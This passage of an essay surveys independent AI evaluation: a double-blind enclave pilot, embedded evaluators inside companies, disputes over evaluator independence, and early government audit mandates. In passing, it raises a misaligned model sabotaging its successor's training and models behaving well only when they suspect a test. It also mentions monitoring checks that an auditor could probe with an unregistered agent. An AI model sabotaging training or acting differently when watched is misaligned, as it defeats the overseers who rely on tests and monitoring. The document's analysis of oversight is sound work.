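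Companies also employ many of the field's leading researchers. When Weidinger and nine colleagues called for a science of evaluation, five of the ten worked for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their employers plainly didn't prevent them from criticising current practice. But when a field's theorists work for the companies it evaluates, the field needs some other way to show that it is independent.

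### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A company can influence an evaluation without meaning to, just by seeing the questions. An outside evaluator testing a commercial model normally sends the questions to the company's computers. The company may promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't check. If the company stores them, they may contaminate the next model's training data.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 language models. The research shows how easily test questions get into training data, but because it concerned public mathematics benchmarks, it doesn't show that companies misuse questions they receive in confidence.

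The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produced. Companies guard these closely because anyone who has them can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that discussions of outside access had focused on companies' secrets and overlooked evaluators' secrets, and that without privacy for evaluators, their independence and results are hard to trust.

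In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to protect both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, use "double-blind" to mean that each side hides something from the other. (In a drug trial, it means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.)

| | Google DeepMind | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | has them | can't see them |
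| Test questions | can't see them | has them |
| Model's answers | can't see them | can see them |

The method depends on a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts everything in its memory. The key stays inside the chip, where no software can read it, so not even the computer's owner can see the data. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the software.

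Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, announces which is larger and deletes both. They load it into an enclave, check the fingerprint to confirm it is the agreed program, and only then send in their balances.

An evaluation works in the same way, but with a model and a set of questions in place of the balances:

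1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that processes the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. Whoever does so can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check that it is running the software they expect.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
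5. Both send their code and their confidential material to the enclave. Either can black out secret parts of the code, and a program then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
6. Both read what they can of the other's code and decide whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

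AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in this way. It used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the unpublished reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

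Google never saw the questions, so the evaluators can also use them to test its next model without leaked questions raising the score. This helps with the problem of accumulation, since evaluators would not have to replace a test just because they had used it once.

The pilot fell short of the design in an important way, because the evaluators had to trust Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them, and here Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model. Google's services helped to sign and verify the fingerprint, and the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators still took less on trust than if they had sent Google their questions in readable form.

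Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses. Half of their technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, whose software ran the test. They published no scores, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but not how safe the model is.

A company can also influence what the public learns even when the questions are hidden. Trask and colleagues mention an AI developer that privately tested 27 versions of its model on a popular leaderboard and then published the best one. It could do the same with a double-blind test unless the evaluator was free to report every attempt. The model also still receives the questions, so it may recognise them as a test.

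The extra computation is small, at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The pilot's model ran on a single specialised chip, but the largest models need many chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model can't reveal everything that matters, however well the evaluator hides the questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that companies often use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for instance by sabotaging its successor's training. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds when one misbehaves, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model.

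Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. They come from outside organisations but work within a company, with roughly the same access as employees. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September, and Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

A week later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on what would make the arrangement credible. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and Hernández-Orallo himself. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

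- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise, and they may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A company may remove passages only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
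- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and the evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why the third condition matters, since readers could not see much of the evidence behind the conclusions.

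OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, among them METR and Apollo Research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, because access was much more restricted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is less critical, praising the choice of evaluators and pointing out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he agrees that the programme doesn't provide employee-level access, and hopes that OpenAI will treat the pilot as a first step.

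Even complete access would not guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point. An evaluator could spend three months in a company's offices, read thousands of documents and come away with only a favourable impression. The visit produces evidence only if the evaluator makes checks that the company could fail. For example, if a company claims to monitor every agent its staff use, an evaluator could start an unregistered agent and see whether the monitoring system detects it.

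Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### How independent are the independent evaluators?

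The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are as independent as its first condition requires. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced links between AI companies, charities and the member organisations. He found a common pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three.

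His main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the organisations. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre that received funding from effective altruists, and directed the AI programme of an effective altruist charity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its donors regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity.

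METR's own conflict-of-interest policy includes a test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies it by asking readers to imagine that the AI companies were BP and Shell, that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and the evaluators, and that the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures". He thinks few people would accept such evaluators as independent.

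He expects the reply that some of the billionaires have given their shares to charity, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the companies. He answers that he is criticising the structure, not anyone's motives, and that the public has to be able to see that evaluators are independent. He concedes that his map of the links is incomplete and that a few members don't fit the pattern. He made the graphic with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

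The links show that people with a stake in AI companies could influence evaluators, but not that they have. In medicine, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence, found that studies with funding from a drug's or device's manufacturer reported favourable results more often than other studies did. Comparing the results of AI evaluators with and without such links would be more informative than mapping the links, but it would be difficult because there are few evaluators and they seldom assess the same thing.

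It also isn't obvious which way any bias would go. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring findings, while one who fears that AI will destroy humanity might prefer alarming ones, and some donors may fit both descriptions. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report doesn't look like an attempt to please a company, but it won't reassure a reader who suspects evaluators of alarmism.

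The Forum's conditions don't fully answer Bak-Coleman. A charity funded by an AI investor is not owned by an AI company, so the evaluators it funds can meet the explicit financial rules. The general duty to disclose conflicts of interest might cover such cases, and the Forum could make this clearer by requiring evaluators to publish their donors' holdings in AI companies.

Different funding would help more, but each source has drawbacks. Companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, but somebody would have to appoint that person. Governments can pay, as Britain and the United States already do, but they want their AI industries to succeed. Whoever pays, many of the people who know enough to evaluate the most advanced models learned how by working for the companies that make them. An evaluation organization that hired none of them would be more independent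 but probably less competent.

Evaluators depend on AI companies for more than money. In *Evaluating AI capabilities*, Torchbearer Community notes that they also need the companies' agreement on access, timing and what they may disclose. It adds that no meaningful rule yet requires anyone to halt or restrict a model because of an evaluation. The group campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has reason to stress these gaps, but OpenAI's pilot supports its point about access. OpenAI decided how much its assessors could see, and they could either accept its terms or not take part.

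### Is the demand for audits ahead of the science?

Governments are acting before evaluators have settled these questions. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

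In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits of the largest AI developers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Ho and colleagues argue that American law on performance measurement and procurement already gives government agencies a mandate to rigorously evaluate their own use of AI. They also call current evaluation practices "strikingly thin".

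Those practices are changing more slowly than the systems, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* In April 2026, five months before the Accord, Tabassi and colleagues were still calling for a research roadmap on how to measure agents, which companies will be hiring auditors to assess.

This does not necessarily make the audits a mistake. American accountants were once in a similar position. In 1933 and 1934 Congress made independent audits a normal requirement for companies that sold shares to the public. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented some $19 million of assets, much of it inventory. Its auditors had checked the paperwork but had not inspected the inventory, because standard practice did not require it. The profession soon made such inspections standard.

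People wanted financial audits before auditors had good methods, and an embarrassing failure then led to better ones. But accountants already knew how to count boxes in a warehouse and only had to start doing it. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and AI evaluators may not be able to wait for their first big failure to improve their methods, because it could do too much harm.

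The value of an early AI audit therefore depends on the question it is meant to answer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas: how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

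A competent auditor can already investigate a company's monitoring and permissions by reading the logs, trying to bypass the controls and comparing the results with the company's claims. Alignment is much harder to audit, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. An auditor who starts work in January 2027 can report which alignment tests the company ran and what kinds of problems they would have missed, but has no established method for certifying that the model is safe.
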